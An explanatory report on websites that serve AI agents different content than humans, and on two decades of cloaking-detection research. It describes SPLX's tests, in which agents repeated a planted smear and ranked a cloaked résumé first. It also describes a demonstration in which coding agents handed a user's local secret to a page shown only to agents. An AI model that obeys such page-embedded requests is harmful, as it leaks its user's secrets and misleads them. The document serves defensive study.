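# Detecting When AI Agents Are Shown Different Web Content Than Human Users

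## What does it mean for a website to show an agent a different page?

Cloaking means serving different content at the same web address depending on who appears to be requesting it. It began as a way to fool search engines, with sites giving one page to the search engine's indexing program and another to human visitors. Agent-targeted cloaking singles out AI agents, which are programs that read web pages on a person's behalf and then report back or act on what they found. People who use these agents generally assume that the agent read the page they would have seen themselves. Checking this requires getting both versions and comparing them, as search engines and security researchers have done with older kinds of cloaking for about twenty years.

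SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a simple test from October 2025. SPLX, which sells security for AI systems, built a website for an invented designer named Zerphina Quortane. Anyone who opened the site in an ordinary browser saw a conventional biography and portfolio. When ChatGPT, Perplexity or one of the new AI browsers requested the same address, the server returned a different page that called Quortane a "Notorious Product Saboteur" and listed made-up project failures and ethical violations. The server told visitors apart using only the User-Agent string, the line in a web request that identifies the client software.

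SPLX tested the site with ChatGPT, the answer engine Perplexity and Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in. In SPLX's combined account of their answers, the tools repeated the planted profile and described Quortane as unreliable, unethical and unfit to hire. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency or verified the source.

SPLX measured the effect in a second test, for which it invented a job posting, scoring criteria and five candidates, each with a résumé on a separate page. Four of the pages were the same for every visitor. The fifth, for a candidate called Natalie Carter, showed inflated titles and extra leadership claims whenever an AI client requested it. Atlas read the pages from the web and ranked Carter first, with 88 points out of 100 against 78 for the runner-up. When given the human versions as downloaded files, the same model ranked Carter last, with 26.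 The other four scores did not change, so the swapped résumé almost certainly changed the ranking. SPLX wrote all the pages itself and reports only one ranking of each kind, so the test is evidence that the trick works, but not of how many sites use it.

### What a server learns from a request

To load a page, a client (a browser or any other program that fetches web pages) sends a short text request to the site's server. The request names the page and includes descriptive lines called headers. One of these is the User-Agent string, which identifies the client. OpenAI publishes the strings its programs send. When ChatGPT fetches a page at a user's request, the string contains "ChatGPT-User/1.0". Any client can set its User-Agent string to any value, including a false one.

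The server also receives the network address the request came from, which it needs to send the reply. An address is much harder to fake than a name. OpenAI publishes the address ranges of its programs, so a site can check whether a request labeled ChatGPT-User comes from OpenAI. A client that identifies itself as an AI agent is a *declared agent*, whether or not it can prove the claim. If the site can confirm the client's name using a published address or a cryptographic signature, the client is a *verified agent*.

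The server usually sends back HTML, the markup language of web pages. On many sites this first response contains little besides scripts, which are programs that the browser runs to fetch the text and insert it into the page. A client that does not run scripts never receives that text, even though nobody meant to hide it. Scripts can also examine the browser's technical traits and report them to the server. Such traits and the client's behaviour over several requests make up a fingerprint, which a server may use to recognise an agent that does not identify itself.

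How much a changed page matters depends on which kind of client receives it. A *crawler* fetches pages in bulk for a search index or for training data. OpenAI runs GPTBot to gather possible training material and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results. Other vendors run similar crawlers. For example, specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists ClaudeBot as Anthropic's training crawler. A false page given to a training crawler may affect a later model slightly or not at all.

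An *on-demand fetcher* such as ChatGPT-User gets a page when a user's question needs it, and whatever the server returns can go straight into the answer. OpenAI says that because a user starts these fetches, they may not be subject to the rules in robots.txt, a file in which a site states which automated visitors it wants to admit. A *browsing agent* operates a real browser, clicking and typing to complete a task. Atlas can do this inside websites where the user is already logged in. A misleading page can then change what the agent does as well as what it tells its user.

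### Cloaking and its forms

Pages differ between visitors for many reasons, and definitions of cloaking vary in which differences they include. Google uses the word only when a site shows search engines and people different content to manipulate rankings and mislead users. One of its examples is a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations and shows people a page about discount drugs. Google does not consider a paywall cloaking as long as Google can see what a paying reader sees.

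An outside observer has only the two copies of the page, so intent is hard to establish. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) uses a distinction based on the copies, which the pair first drew in an earlier workshop paper. *Syntactic cloaking* is any case in which a site sends different content to a crawler than to real users. *Semantic cloaking* is the subset in which the copies differ in meaning in a way likely to deceive a search engine's ranking. In their example, a page sells iPods to people, while the crawler's copy also contains camera and laptop brand names and phrases such as "cheap plane ticket".

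Wu and Davison saw why the distinction matters when they checked roughly 1,000 cloaked pages by hand and found many that did no harm. Some servers added a session identifier, a code that distinguishes one visitor from another, to the links in the browser's copy. They left it out of the crawler's copy because crawlers would otherwise have treated the page as new on every visit. Other sites left advertising links out of the crawler's copy, which even helped the search engines, because they treated a link as a vote for the page it pointed to. Perkins, an earlier writer they cite, had taken the stricter view that any cloaking based on the visitor's identity is spam, whatever the content, because its purpose is to influence rankings. Wu and Davison thought it unfair to penalise the harmless cases.

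An agent produces an answer instead of a ranking, so the test of meaning has to shift to what the user ends up believing. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) addresses this as a separate question. It defines agent-targeted cloaking as any difference in content that a site makes for an AI agent, provided the difference exceeds the page variation, which is how much the page changes anyway between two fetches by the same kind of client. The definition does not assume malice. In Wu and Davison's terms, this is syntactic cloaking with the agent in place of the crawler.

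Chen and colleagues sort the ways of treating an agent differently into six forms. *Denial* is refusal of the page, by an error message, for example, or a challenge page meant to keep programs out. They count it separately from cloaking, and it is the only form that the agent itself can notice. The other five are kinds of alteration, in which the agent gets a page, but a changed one:

- *Reduction* removes something, as when an article reaches the agent without its tables of original data.
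- *Substitution* puts other content in place of what people see. Quortane's second biography is a plain instance.
- *Augmentation* adds to the human page. The iPod page with its camera brands did this to crawlers long before there were AI agents.
- *Prerendering* is a sanctioned variant of augmentation: a browser gets a nearly empty page with scripts to fill it, while the agent gets the finished text directly from the server.
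- *Agent-directed text* addresses the AI system itself, for instance by instructing assistants how to describe a company.

### Open and defensive differences

People can read much of the text that sites prepare for machines. Some sites offer each page in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and links with simple symbols, because it spares a language model the menus, styling and scripts. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites, sells the conversion as a feature. A client can ask for Markdown in its request headers whatever name it gives, so a person can get the same version. Other sites send Markdown only to clients with an AI name, so the version a client receives depends on how it identifies itself.

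WordStream describes llms.txt as a Markdown file at the root of a site that summarises the site and links to its most important content. Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed it in 2024 so that AI systems could find their way around a site without crawling everything. It is not cloaking, because everyone who requests the file gets the same text, although few people would think to open it. Chen and colleagues found that some sites also use the file to tell models which of their products to recommend. It is unclear how many models read these instructions. The marketing software company Ahrefs looked at 137,000 sites in May 2026 and, according to WordStream, found that 97% of the existing files had received no requests.

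Some sites use decoys to protect their text from scrapers (programs that copy content in bulk). A site may give scrapers worthless pages in place of the real ones, or lead them into a tarpit, a maze of generated pages that wastes their time. Cloudflare announced a product of this kind, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. Decoys meet the definition of cloaking even though their purpose is defensive, and their content can be deliberately false. If a site mistakes a fetcher working for an ordinary user for a scraper, the user may get an answer based on the decoy.

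### The dispute over separate pages for language models

Search marketers disagree about whether a site may serve language models a different page from the one people see. King (2026) argues in *The Case for Cloaking for Large Language Models* that it may, and provides the code. King wants to protect original material, such as a dataset that took six months to collect, from competitors who can tell a chatbot to read the page, extract the data and write a new version for another site. King advises site owners to load the valuable passages with a script and block that script for every client that identifies itself as an AI. People still see the full page, and so does Google's crawler, which runs scripts. AI crawlers mostly don't run them. King cites an analysis by Vercel and MERJ of more than 500 million GPTBot fetches, which found no sign that GPTBot ran any scripts.

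King recommends Markdown for the rest of the page, arguing that AI crawlers give up on slow sites. One Cloudflare announcement took 16,180 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown. King also advises site owners not to hide material that they want chatbots to cite, never to cloak for Google, and to expect a determined competitor to get through by identifying itself as an ordinary browser.

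Some firms sell brands a parallel copy of their website for AI crawlers. Previsible's *The Internet Is Splitting in Two* presents one such product, the Everything Cache, whose pages are tagged to keep search engines from indexing them.

Conductor's *What Is AEO Cloaking?*, by contrast, calls all of this an old offence under a new name, and lists Adobe's LLM Optimizer and Scrunch's Agent Experience Platform as tools to avoid. Conductor also sells a product for answer engine optimisation (AEO), the effort to appear in AI answers. Its better arguments are practical. Google's AI answers draw on the same index as its ordinary search, so a site that misidentifies Google's crawler as an AI client risks a penalty in both. A separate copy can also come to differ from the page that people see, so that the site ends up cloaking by accident. Conductor also warns that AI companies may come to distrust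 sites with two versions, but this is speculation. It gives no example of this happening, and its examples of penalised sites predate AI search.

Search engine staff have mostly called the practice pointless. In November 2025, the search consultant Lily Ray asked publicly about separate Markdown pages for language models. According to PPC Land (2026), John Mueller of Google replied that models had read normal web pages from the beginning and asked, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's Bing said that Bing would fetch both versions anyway to check their similarity, and that versions no human reads are often neglected and broken. PPC Land presents these replies as warnings about breaking search policy, but the quotes are about usefulness and upkeep. Mueller elsewhere called converting pages to Markdown "such a stupid idea", according to Search Engine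 Roundtable's *Google On Serving Markdown Pages To LLM Crawlers*.

Google has also been somewhat inconsistent. In its May 2026 guide, it told site owners that they don't need llms.txt or Markdown files to appear in its AI search, but its Chrome browser then began auditing sites for llms.txt, as TechWyse noted in *Google Publishes First Official AI Search Optimization Guide*. A Search Engine Journal writer objected that such advice covers only getting cited in AI answers, and that autonomous agents are a separate issue.

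Much of the disagreement is about whose rules apply. Google's ban applies to sites that want to appear in Google. OpenAI seems to have no equivalent. King treats that gap as permission, while Ivan Vlahov, one of the SPLX researchers, complained about it in CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content*. As for deception, a Markdown page that faithfully repeats the human one is syntactic cloaking at most. King's withheld data are harder to excuse. The site has a fair interest in keeping them from competitors, but an honest user who asks an agent about the page gets an answer that omits the most valuable part without any hint of the omission.

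### A page that asks only agents for a secret

The marketers want attention or protection, but a hostile site can use the same mechanism against the agent's user. Zychlinski (2025), who works at the software company JFrog, demonstrated this in September 2025 in *A Whole New World*, using a small internal website with a page of documentation for programmers. A script on the server judged whether each visitor was a person or an agent. It showed people the documentation, and showed agents a page asking them to authenticate first with a secret value stored on the user's own machine. Zychlinski sent an agent to the page through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running it in turn on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack succeeded with all three models.

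In this design, the agent receives the real documentation after it hands over the secret, so the task finishes normally and the user has no reason to investigate. A user who did investigate would find a harmless page, as would a security scanner that the server did not identify as an agent. Cloaking conceals the request for the secret. An agent willing to give away a secret might well do so on a page that everyone can see, but someone could notice the request there and report it.

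The experiment provides limited evidence. It used one test page and no real sites, with one agent program and three models that now have successors. Zychlinski does not report the number of attempts or a comparison with the same request on an uncloaked page.

### The missing human witness

People using a search engine could always notice cloaking for themselves. Someone who searched for travel destinations and clicked on a result saw the page that the site showed to people, and if it sold discount drugs, the mismatch was obvious. Google still invites users to report such sites. Chen and colleagues observe that an agent's user never sees the page, because the agent reads it and gives the user only an answer. A chatbot may read 30 or 40 pages for a single reply, according to Search Engine Journal, and the user opens none of them. In 2026, automated clients also made most of the requests for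 web pages on Cloudflare's network (57.5%).

Checking the chatbot's source does not help much. Vlahov told CyberScoop that when a user doubts the answer and clicks the link, the normal website opens and everything on it is fine. "It feels like a hallucination," Vlahov said, meaning a false statement that a language model produces without outside influence. The searcher who landed on a page of discount drugs could tell that the site was at fault, but the agent's user has a wrong answer and an innocent-looking page, and will probably blame the agent.

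## How did search engines catch cloaking by fetching a page under two names?

Complaints from searchers reveal only the cloaking that somebody notices. To find it in bulk, a search engine can request the same address twice, once under its crawler's name and once under a browser's, and compare the copies. Outsiders can run the same test by sending "Googlebot" as the User-Agent string in one of the requests. The search engines have said little about their own methods, and much of the published work comes from researchers at Lehigh University, Microsoft and the University of California, San Diego, who studied cloaking between 2005 and 2011.

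### Why two copies are not enough

Two copies of a page can differ even when the site ignores the visitor's name. News sites add headlines, some servers print the time on every page, and banner advertisements rotate. Wu and Davison mention a college home page that shows a different professor on every visit. They also cite a study by Cho and Garcia-Molina in which about 20% of web pages changed on every visit and about 40% changed within a week.

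Fetching both copies at the same moment helps with breaking news but not with rotating ads, because the server picks a new ad for each request. This was still a problem in 2026, when Chen and colleagues compared pages without correcting for it and flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

Najork, a search researcher, patented a different method in 2005. A toolbar in people's browsers would send the search engine a signature of each page they saw, and the engine would compare it with its crawler's copy. The signatures would have come from pages served to real people on ordinary home and office connections. But a rotating advertisement also changes the signature, so Wu and Davison thought it would be hard to tell a changing page from a cloaked one this way.

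### Subtracting the page's own variation

Wu and Davison presented their solution in 2005 at the *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*. They proposed fetching the page twice under the same name to measure how much it changes by itself, then counting only the difference between names that exceeds that amount. Most later methods keep this principle but apply it in different ways.

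The simplest version needs three copies, two fetched as a crawler and one as a browser. It works as follows:

1. Reduce each copy to the set of distinct terms in its HTML, counting a term once however often it appears.
2. Count the terms that differ between the two crawler copies. Call this number N<sub>CC</sub>.
3. Count the terms that differ between the browser copy and the first crawler copy. Call this number N<sub>BC</sub>.
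4. Subtract. If N<sub>BC</sub> − N<sub>CC</sub> is above zero, the page is a candidate for cloaking.

Suppose the two crawler copies of a shop's page differ by 12 terms, and the browser copy differs from the crawler copy by 70. The excess is 58 terms. If the threshold is 40, that is too many to attribute to the page's usual changes, so the test flags the page. A busy news page might differ by 160 terms between browser and crawler, but if its two crawler copies differ by 150, the excess is only 10 and the test does not flag it.

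Wu and Davison tried this on 250,000 pages, drawn at random from a collection of search results for 412 queries and the pages linked to them. On 23,475 pages, the browser copy differed from the crawler copies more than the crawler copies differed from each other. They sorted these pages into ten bands by the size of the excess and checked 30 from each band by hand. The larger the excess, the more often they found cloaking.

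With no threshold beyond zero, the test's *precision*, the share of flagged pages that really are cloaked, was only about 0.36. At a threshold of 40 terms, precision rose to 0.58, but *recall*, the share of cloaked pages that the test flags, fell to 0.67. About 9,100 pages exceeded that threshold, so some 3,800 of them would have been false alarms. A threshold of 20 would have scored slightly better on the combined measure that the two researchers used to choose a threshold. They estimated from the hand checks that about 7,800 of the 250,000 pages, or 3%, served crawlers something different.

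The recall figure overstates the test's performance because Wu and Davison looked for cloaked pages only among the candidates, leaving the other 226,000 pages unchecked. The timing also made some cloaking hard to detect. They fetched the two crawler copies a day apart, but fetched the browser copy at almost the same time as the crawler copy they compared it with. As a result, 100 words of cloaking could go undetected on a page that gained 100 new words overnight.

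Counting links instead of words gave fewer candidates (8,205) but better ones. At a threshold of five links, precision was 0.73 and recall 0.70, again measured only among the candidates. With a threshold above 20 links, precision exceeded 0.9. Links probably make a better signal because a page's wording changes more often than its set of links.

The set-up had a more basic flaw. All the browser requests came from Lehigh University's network and all the Googlebot requests from a commercial Verizon line. Because the name and the network address changed together, either could have caused a difference in a site's response. An auditor who tests an agent's name from a cloud server and a browser's name from an office makes the same mistake.

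### Four copies and the terms that stay put

For a smaller collection, Wu and Davison sent every request from the university and changed only the name. They gathered 257 popular queries from lists published by Google, Lycos, Ask Jeeves and AOL, and took Google's top 200 results for each, which gave them 47,170 distinct pages. They fetched each page four times, alternating between a crawler's name and a browser's, starting with the crawler's.

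Using four copies of the page, two fetched as a crawler and two as a browser, makes the test more precise. A site that cloaks should consistently send one version to the crawler and another to the browser. The test counts the terms that appear in both crawler copies but neither browser copy, plus those that appear in both browser copies but neither crawler copy. This excludes a headline or advertisement that appears in only one copy.

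Alternating the two names across the four fetches also prevents a single page update from looking like cloaking, because the new words appear in every later copy, whichever name fetched it. If both crawler copies had come first, an update just before the browser fetches would have produced the same pattern as cloaking.

Chance can still produce that pattern. Wu and Davison imagine a page that shows one of four pictures at random. If the crawler gets the same picture twice and the browser never gets it, the picture's file name counts as evidence of cloaking. When all four pictures are equally likely, this or the reverse happens in 15 of 64 cases, almost a quarter. But each coincidence adds only a term or two to the count, so a threshold removes most of these false positives.

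At a threshold of eight terms, the four-copy test had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.88, and it flagged 4,083 pages, about 9% of the collection. The precision and recall are rough because they are based on ten hand-checked pages in each of ten bands. They are also not directly comparable with the three-copy test's figures, because cloaking was more common among results for popular queries, and any test appears more precise when more of the pages it checks are cloaked.

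Wu and Davison examined 100 of the pages the test flagged and judged that only 33 were meant to manipulate rankings, while 35 were acceptable and 32 were unclear. If that sample is typical, about 3% of the results for popular queries were deceptive. One page gave the crawler a long list of phrases such as "role playing games" that the browser's copy lacked. Other sites sent the crawler text and the browser a Flash animation, which crawlers could not read. The unclear cases included sites that sent people a login page and the crawler the full article.

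The test also misses any site that checks IP addresses. Such a site can recognise that a request claiming to be from Googlebot actually comes from a university and serve it the page meant for people, so the four copies will match.

### Making the comparison affordable

Fetching each page four times requires a lot of crawling for an index of billions of pages. In a 2006 paper, Wu and Davison reduced this load with a two-step method that also separated deceptive cloaking from the harmless kind.

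The filter in the first step compares one crawler copy of a page with one browser copy. It keeps the page only if the crawler's copy contains more than three terms that the browser's copy lacks, ignoring terms with digits. Wu and Davison reasoned that spammers are greedy and would not bother to cloak a page for a handful of extra words. Because the filter looks only for additions, it would miss a site that gave the crawler a shortened page with nothing new in it. Checking only for additions was sensible against keyword spam, but it would work poorly for agents, which a site can mislead by leaving something out.

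For each page that passes the filter, the method fetches two more copies and computes 162 features from all four. Some features describe a single copy, such as its number of links. Others describe how the copies differ, both between the two names and between two fetches under the same name. A support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two classes, then classifies the page as deceptive or not. Several of the most useful features came from the headers that a server returns with a page, because spammers had stuffed keywords into the headers they sent to crawlers.

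The pair hand-labelled pages from their earlier collection, 539 as deceptive and 746 as not. They trained the classifier on 60% of these pages and tested it on the rest. Over five such random splits, precision averaged 93% and recall 85%. These figures may be too high, because the labelled set included many pages from the same sites, and a random split can put nearly identical pages from one site in both the training and test sets.

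A trial on new pages largely settled that doubt. Wu and Davison applied the method to 4.38 million pages listed in the Open Directory Project, a web directory edited by volunteers. The filter kept 364,993 of them, about 8%, and the classifier marked 46,806 of those as deceptive. In a hand-checked sample of 400 pages that had passed the filter, the classifier's precision was 91.5% and its recall was 82.7%. Wu and Davison concluded that more than 1% of the directory used deceptive cloaking, and called this a lower bound because they had again faked only the name. The method needed about 9.5 million fetches, compared with 17.5 million for fetching every page four times.

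They also tested whether the extra copies helped. With only the 66 features that could be computed from a single pair, recall rose slightly to 90%, but precision fell to 77%. Nearly one in four pages flagged as cloaking would have been flagged wrongly, compared with fewer than one in ten with four copies. Because the pages and training examples were the same in both cases, this is the most direct evidence in these studies that measuring page variation helps.

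### Choosing which pages to check

Another way to reduce the number of fetches is to look where cloaking is profitable. Chellapilla and Chickering of Microsoft Live Labs tested this in a 2006 paper for the *Second International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (AIRWeb). From the logs of Microsoft's search engine, they took the 5,000 most popular queries of a month and the 5,000 queries that earned the most advertising revenue in a day. Only 826 queries were on both lists. They collected the top 200 results for each query from Google, MSN Search and Ask.com, yielding 1.49 million distinct URLs for the popular queries and 1.28 million for the high-revenue ones.

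Their procedure stops as soon as it finds no sign of cloaking on a page. It first fetches one copy as Microsoft's crawler and one as Internet Explorer. The two copies had identical HTML for 70 to 75% of addresses, and another 13.5% had identical text after the markup was removed. Only about 12% of pages needed a second pair of copies, so the average was about 2.1 downloads per address.

For the remaining pages, Chellapilla and Chickering divided where Wu and Davison had subtracted. They measured the difference between two copies as

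D = 1 − 2 × (words in common) ÷ (total words in both copies),

counting repeated words each time. Two copies of 500 words that share 400 have a difference of 0.2. Dividing by the total keeps long pages from looking suspicious merely because they have more words to change. The cloaking score is the smaller of the two crawler–browser differences divided by the larger of the two same-client differences. If the crawler and browser copies differ by 0.20 in one round and 0.25 in the other, while the same-client differences are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4.

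The division hardly mattered, because the best threshold for the score was zero. At that threshold, a page counted as cloaking spam whenever fetches under the two names returned different text in both rounds, however much the page varied by itself. This crude rule was right for 73.1% of the flagged pages from popular queries and 98.5% of those from lucrative ones, so its accuracy depended mostly on the choice of queries. The hand labels recorded whether a page was spam, not whether it was cloaked, so a spam page with a rotating advertisement could count as a success.

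By this measure, about 6% of the results for popular queries were cloaking spam, compared with nearly 10% for lucrative ones. In each list of 5,000 queries, the worst 100 had, on average, ten times as many cloaked results as the others. A search engine could therefore find a good deal of the spam by checking a small set of queries often. This concentration also means that estimates of how common cloaking is depend heavily on which pages researchers check.

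### Dagger and the search scams of 2011

By 2011, much cloaking served outright fraud. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) give an example in *Cloak and Dagger* from a search for a television personality's Twitter account. One Google result appeared to be about her, but clicking it led through a chain of redirects to a page selling fake antivirus software. When the researchers requested the same address under Googlebot's name, they got the site's harmless front page.

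These scammers often check more than the name. A browser that follows a link usually reports the page it came from in a header called Referer (the misspelling is part of the standard). A site can use this header to show the scam only to people who arrive from a search engine, so the owner of a hacked site who types in the address sees nothing wrong.

Wang and colleagues built Dagger to catch these pages while they were still active. It visited each search result three times: as a user who had clicked on the result, as Googlebot, and as a user who had come directly. Dagger compared the first two visits to detect cloaking and used the third to find which sites also checked the Referer header. About 35% of cloaked results in one measurement depended on the name alone, and most of those were not malicious. Pages that checked both the name and the Referer header were nearly always malicious.

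Dagger had to be fast, so it did without a trained classifier and without repeat fetches under the same name. It narrowed the results down in steps:

- It discarded addresses where either visit ended in an error, about 4% of the total.
- It removed pages whose two copies had nearly the same text. To judge this it used shingling, which turns short overlapping stretches of text into numerical signatures and compares the sets. If the sets differed by 10% or less, the page was out. Nearly 90% of addresses left at this step.
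- It compared the user's copy with the snippet, the short excerpt that a search engine prints under a result. If enough of the snippet appeared on the page, the searcher had got what the result promised. This removed 56% of the remaining pages.
- It compared the structure of the two copies, meaning their HTML tags and how these nest inside each other. A blog's text changes daily, but its layout rarely does.

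The structural step looks at a part of the page that seldom changes, so Dagger doesn't have to measure how much the page varies. The snippet is even more useful because it contains some of what the real Googlebot received at its real address, which an outsider can't obtain by faking Googlebot's name. The error step, however, prevents Dagger from detecting sites that simply refuse Googlebot, because it drops them before any comparison.

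In hand-checked samples of flagged results, 29 of 317 from Google (9.1%) and 9 of 75 from Yahoo (12%) were harmless, although the sites had served different content. Wang and colleagues could not say how many cloaked pages Dagger missed.

They argued that checking addresses would not help a scammer escape detection. A scam site has to show real users the scam to earn money, and it has to show the real Googlebot a page worth ranking. If the site recognized Dagger as a false Googlebot, it would still have to serve Dagger a page. Serving the scam would risk exposing it to security researchers, and serving anything else would create the difference that Dagger looks for. To test the argument, they fetched 20,000 cloaked pages through Google Translate, which makes its requests from Google's own addresses. More than half of the sites checked the address, and Dagger had caught all of those.

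That result is weaker than it sounds, because the 20,000 pages seem to have come from Dagger's own detections. If so, a perfect score was guaranteed, since a site that risked showing the scam to the false Googlebot would never have entered the sample. The argument also depends on the scammer's fear of exposure. A site with nothing to hide from people can safely give every unverified client the page that people see.

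From March to August 2011, Dagger examined more than 47 million search results. Every four hours it ran trending queries from Google, Alexa and Twitter, along with Google's suggested completions, and once a day it ran 230 fixed queries about medicines. The table gives the average share of cloaked pages among the top 100 results. The figures for trending queries cover the period up to May 4.

| Search engine | Trending queries | Pharmacy queries |
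|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.11% | 9.4% |
| Yahoo | 0.84% | 7.7% |
| Bing | 0.25% | 4.0% |

The gap between the columns probably exists because scammers have only hours to get a page ranked for a trending topic but can work for years on ranking for "viagra". Individual queries varied even more, with 61% of Google's results cloaked for "viagra 50mg canada", compared with 7% for the median pharmacy query. Wang and colleagues found large networks of spam pages in Google's and Yahoo's results that never appeared in Bing's, and concluded that the scammers were not targeting Bing, so its low figures do not show that it was better at detecting cloaking.

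When Wang and colleagues rechecked cloaked results for trending queries on Google, nearly 40% had left the top 100 within a day. Ordinary turnover explains part of that drop, since 20% of all results left over the same period, but Google was removing or demoting cloaked pages faster than others. More than 80% of the pages were still cloaked after a week. A single check can therefore find a long-running cloaked page, but it reveals little about how many people the search engine is still sending there.

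### Rotating the name

Researchers studying search spam used two names to test whether sites showed search crawlers different content than they showed people. Researchers can also send the same request under a series of names to learn how much the name affects the response. This is called user-agent rotation.

Pham, Santos and Freire reported on more than 9 million requests to 1.3 million websites in *Understanding Website Behavior based on User Agent*, presented at the information retrieval conference SIGIR in 2016. They took one address per site from the Open Directory Project and requested it under six identities: Googlebot, Bing's crawler, the Chrome browser, the widely used open-source crawler Nutch, their own little-known crawler ACHE, and an empty string.

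About 85,000 sites, or 6.5%, did not return the same status code to all six. A status code is the number a server uses to report the outcome of a request, such as 200 for success or 403 for "forbidden". Refusals depended strongly on the name. Nutch received a 403 from 39,147 sites, Bing's crawler from 16,483, Googlebot from 15,365, Chrome from 4,646 and the little-known ACHE from 2,127. Pham and colleagues suspected that many sites had recognised the false Googlebot, because Google publishes its crawler's addresses. That would help explain why sites refused it more often than ACHE.

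They also sent requests through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address by relaying traffic through volunteers' computers. These requests used the name ACHE, which sites had refused least often when requests came from an ordinary address. Through Tor, only about 21% of the sites responded at all, and most of those returned an error, so the network a request comes from can easily matter more than the name it gives.

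That finding casts some doubt on the main comparison, because Pham and colleagues sent each identity from a different machine with its own address. They did this to make the experiment harder to notice, but it introduced the same flaw as in the 2005 study of 250,000 pages. If one of the six addresses had a bad reputation, its effect would look like an effect of the name sent from that address. A gap as large as the one between Nutch and ACHE is hard to explain this way, but the smaller gaps may be due to address reputation.

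Pham and colleagues' figure for content is harder to use. Of the 717,000 addresses that returned a success code to all six names, about 29% sent pages of different lengths, which they took as a sign that sites treat the names differently. But they never fetched a page twice under one name, so the figure includes pages whose length changed for other reasons, such as a rotating advertisement or a longer time stamp. Cho and Garcia-Molina had found that about 20% of pages changed on every visit, and with six copies there are more chances for two to differ, so this variation alone could account for most of the 29%.

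Intumwayase, Laperdrix and two colleagues (2023) did control for it in *UA-Radar*, and the difference disappeared. They visited home pages with three browser engines, Chromium, Firefox and WebKit (the engine of Safari). Each engine sent its usual name on some visits and the word "None" on others. They fetched each page twice under each name and kept only what the two copies had in common, much as the four-copy test does. They then compared what was left under the two names. Before any scripts ran, the pages were 100% similar on average in their structure, text, scripts and styling.

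The crawl visited each of 11,252 home pages 24 times, which the paper counts as 270,048 pages. Once scripts had run, 955 of the sites (8.4%) differed. Scripts from advertising companies caused 93% of the changes in page content, mostly by accident, because they could not handle an unknown browser. Scripts for bot detection and content delivery caused the rest. On 22 sites, the nameless browser got a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or an error. Comparing only the first HTML responses would have missed all of these changes.

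Intumwayase and Laperdrix's evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that websites no longer choose their content by the User-Agent string. They dropped every site on which any of the 24 visits failed, so they may have excluded sites that refused "None" (no name) outright. Another 584 sites may be misleading for a different reason: they sent a header indicating that the response may depend on the User-Agent string, which suggests that some of them had other versions for names the crawl did not use. Most importantly, the study used only browser names or no name at all, so it doesn't show what happens when the name belongs to a crawler or an AI agent. Chen and colleagues use the result as a baseline for how little a page changes when one browser name replaces another.

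## How did security researchers expose cloaking with many browsers and networks?

Rotating the name a visitor's software reports exposes only the sites that choose their content by that name. By 2006, some spammers were also checking how visitors had reached the page, and showed spam only to those who had clicked on a search result. Wang and Ma (2006), in *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, describe an address on a University of Virginia website that had three versions. Crawlers got a page stuffed with keywords, people who clicked on a search result got advertisements for drugs, and anyone who typed in the address got a "page not found" message. An investigator who switched from a crawler's name to a browser's would have seen the keywords and then the error message, but not the advertisements.

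In the simplest form of click-through cloaking, the server checks the Referer header. Investigators could get past this by searching for the page's own address and clicking on the result. Spammers responded by looking for such searches in the header, since ordinary users rarely type "site:" or "url:" into a search engine. But a server cannot verify that a Referer header is genuine. Wang and Ma of Microsoft Research wrote a program that inserted a false header, and it retrieved the spam from every page they tested that relied on this check.

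Some spammers therefore moved the check into a script on the page, which read the referring address from the browser. Because anyone can download and study such a script, others used one that only collected the referring address and sent it to their server, which made the decision where outsiders couldn't inspect it.

Wang and Ma built a scanner that actually clicked on search results, instead of countering each variant separately. It guessed the spammer's keywords from the page's address, searched for them, inserted a link to the suspect page into the results and clicked on it. It then visited the page again directly. If the two visits led to different domains, the scanner flagged the page. They argued that honest websites have no reason to send searchers to a different domain, so the difference was itself a sign of spam.

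Wang and Ma tested the scanner on 736 addresses from a search engine's top-ten results that human experts had marked as spam. It flagged 53. It no longer flagged two of these when it repeated the visits, and one was a false alarm caused by a site that rotated its destinations. The remaining 50 (6.8%) are a lower bound, because the scanner compared only where each visit ended and missed sites that changed the page without sending the visitor elsewhere. The researchers also scanned sites hosted near five suspicious ones. Between 33% and 99% of the pages in these neighbourhoods used cloaking, 11,973 pages in all.

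### Ten cloaking packages

Ten years later, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, began *Cloak of Visibility* (2016) by searching underground forums for cloaking software. They obtained the ten most discussed packages, priced from $167 to $13,188. Some were simple plugins for the publishing system WordPress, while others included a customised web server. The table lists the signals that the six most sophisticated packages used.

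| Signal | What the software checks | Packages (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Whether the address is on a list of crawlers or security companies | 6 |
| User-Agent string | Whether the name contains a word such as "google", "bingbot" or "spider" | 6 |
| Referer | Whether the visitor came from a search engine | 6 |
| Reverse DNS | Whether the domain name attached to the address belongs to a search company | 4 |
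| Location | Which country the address is in | 4 |
| JavaScript | Whether the client runs scripts | 3 |
| Search terms | Whether the Referer contains expected words such as "viagra" | 2 |
| Repeat visits | Whether the same address has visited in the past 24 hours | 2 |
| Order of clicks | Whether the visitor clicked through from an earlier page within minutes | 2 |

Researchers already knew of subtler ways to recognise a browser, such as by its list of fonts, but the sellers had not adopted them. Invernizzi and colleagues thought the sellers had no reason to while the simple checks worked.

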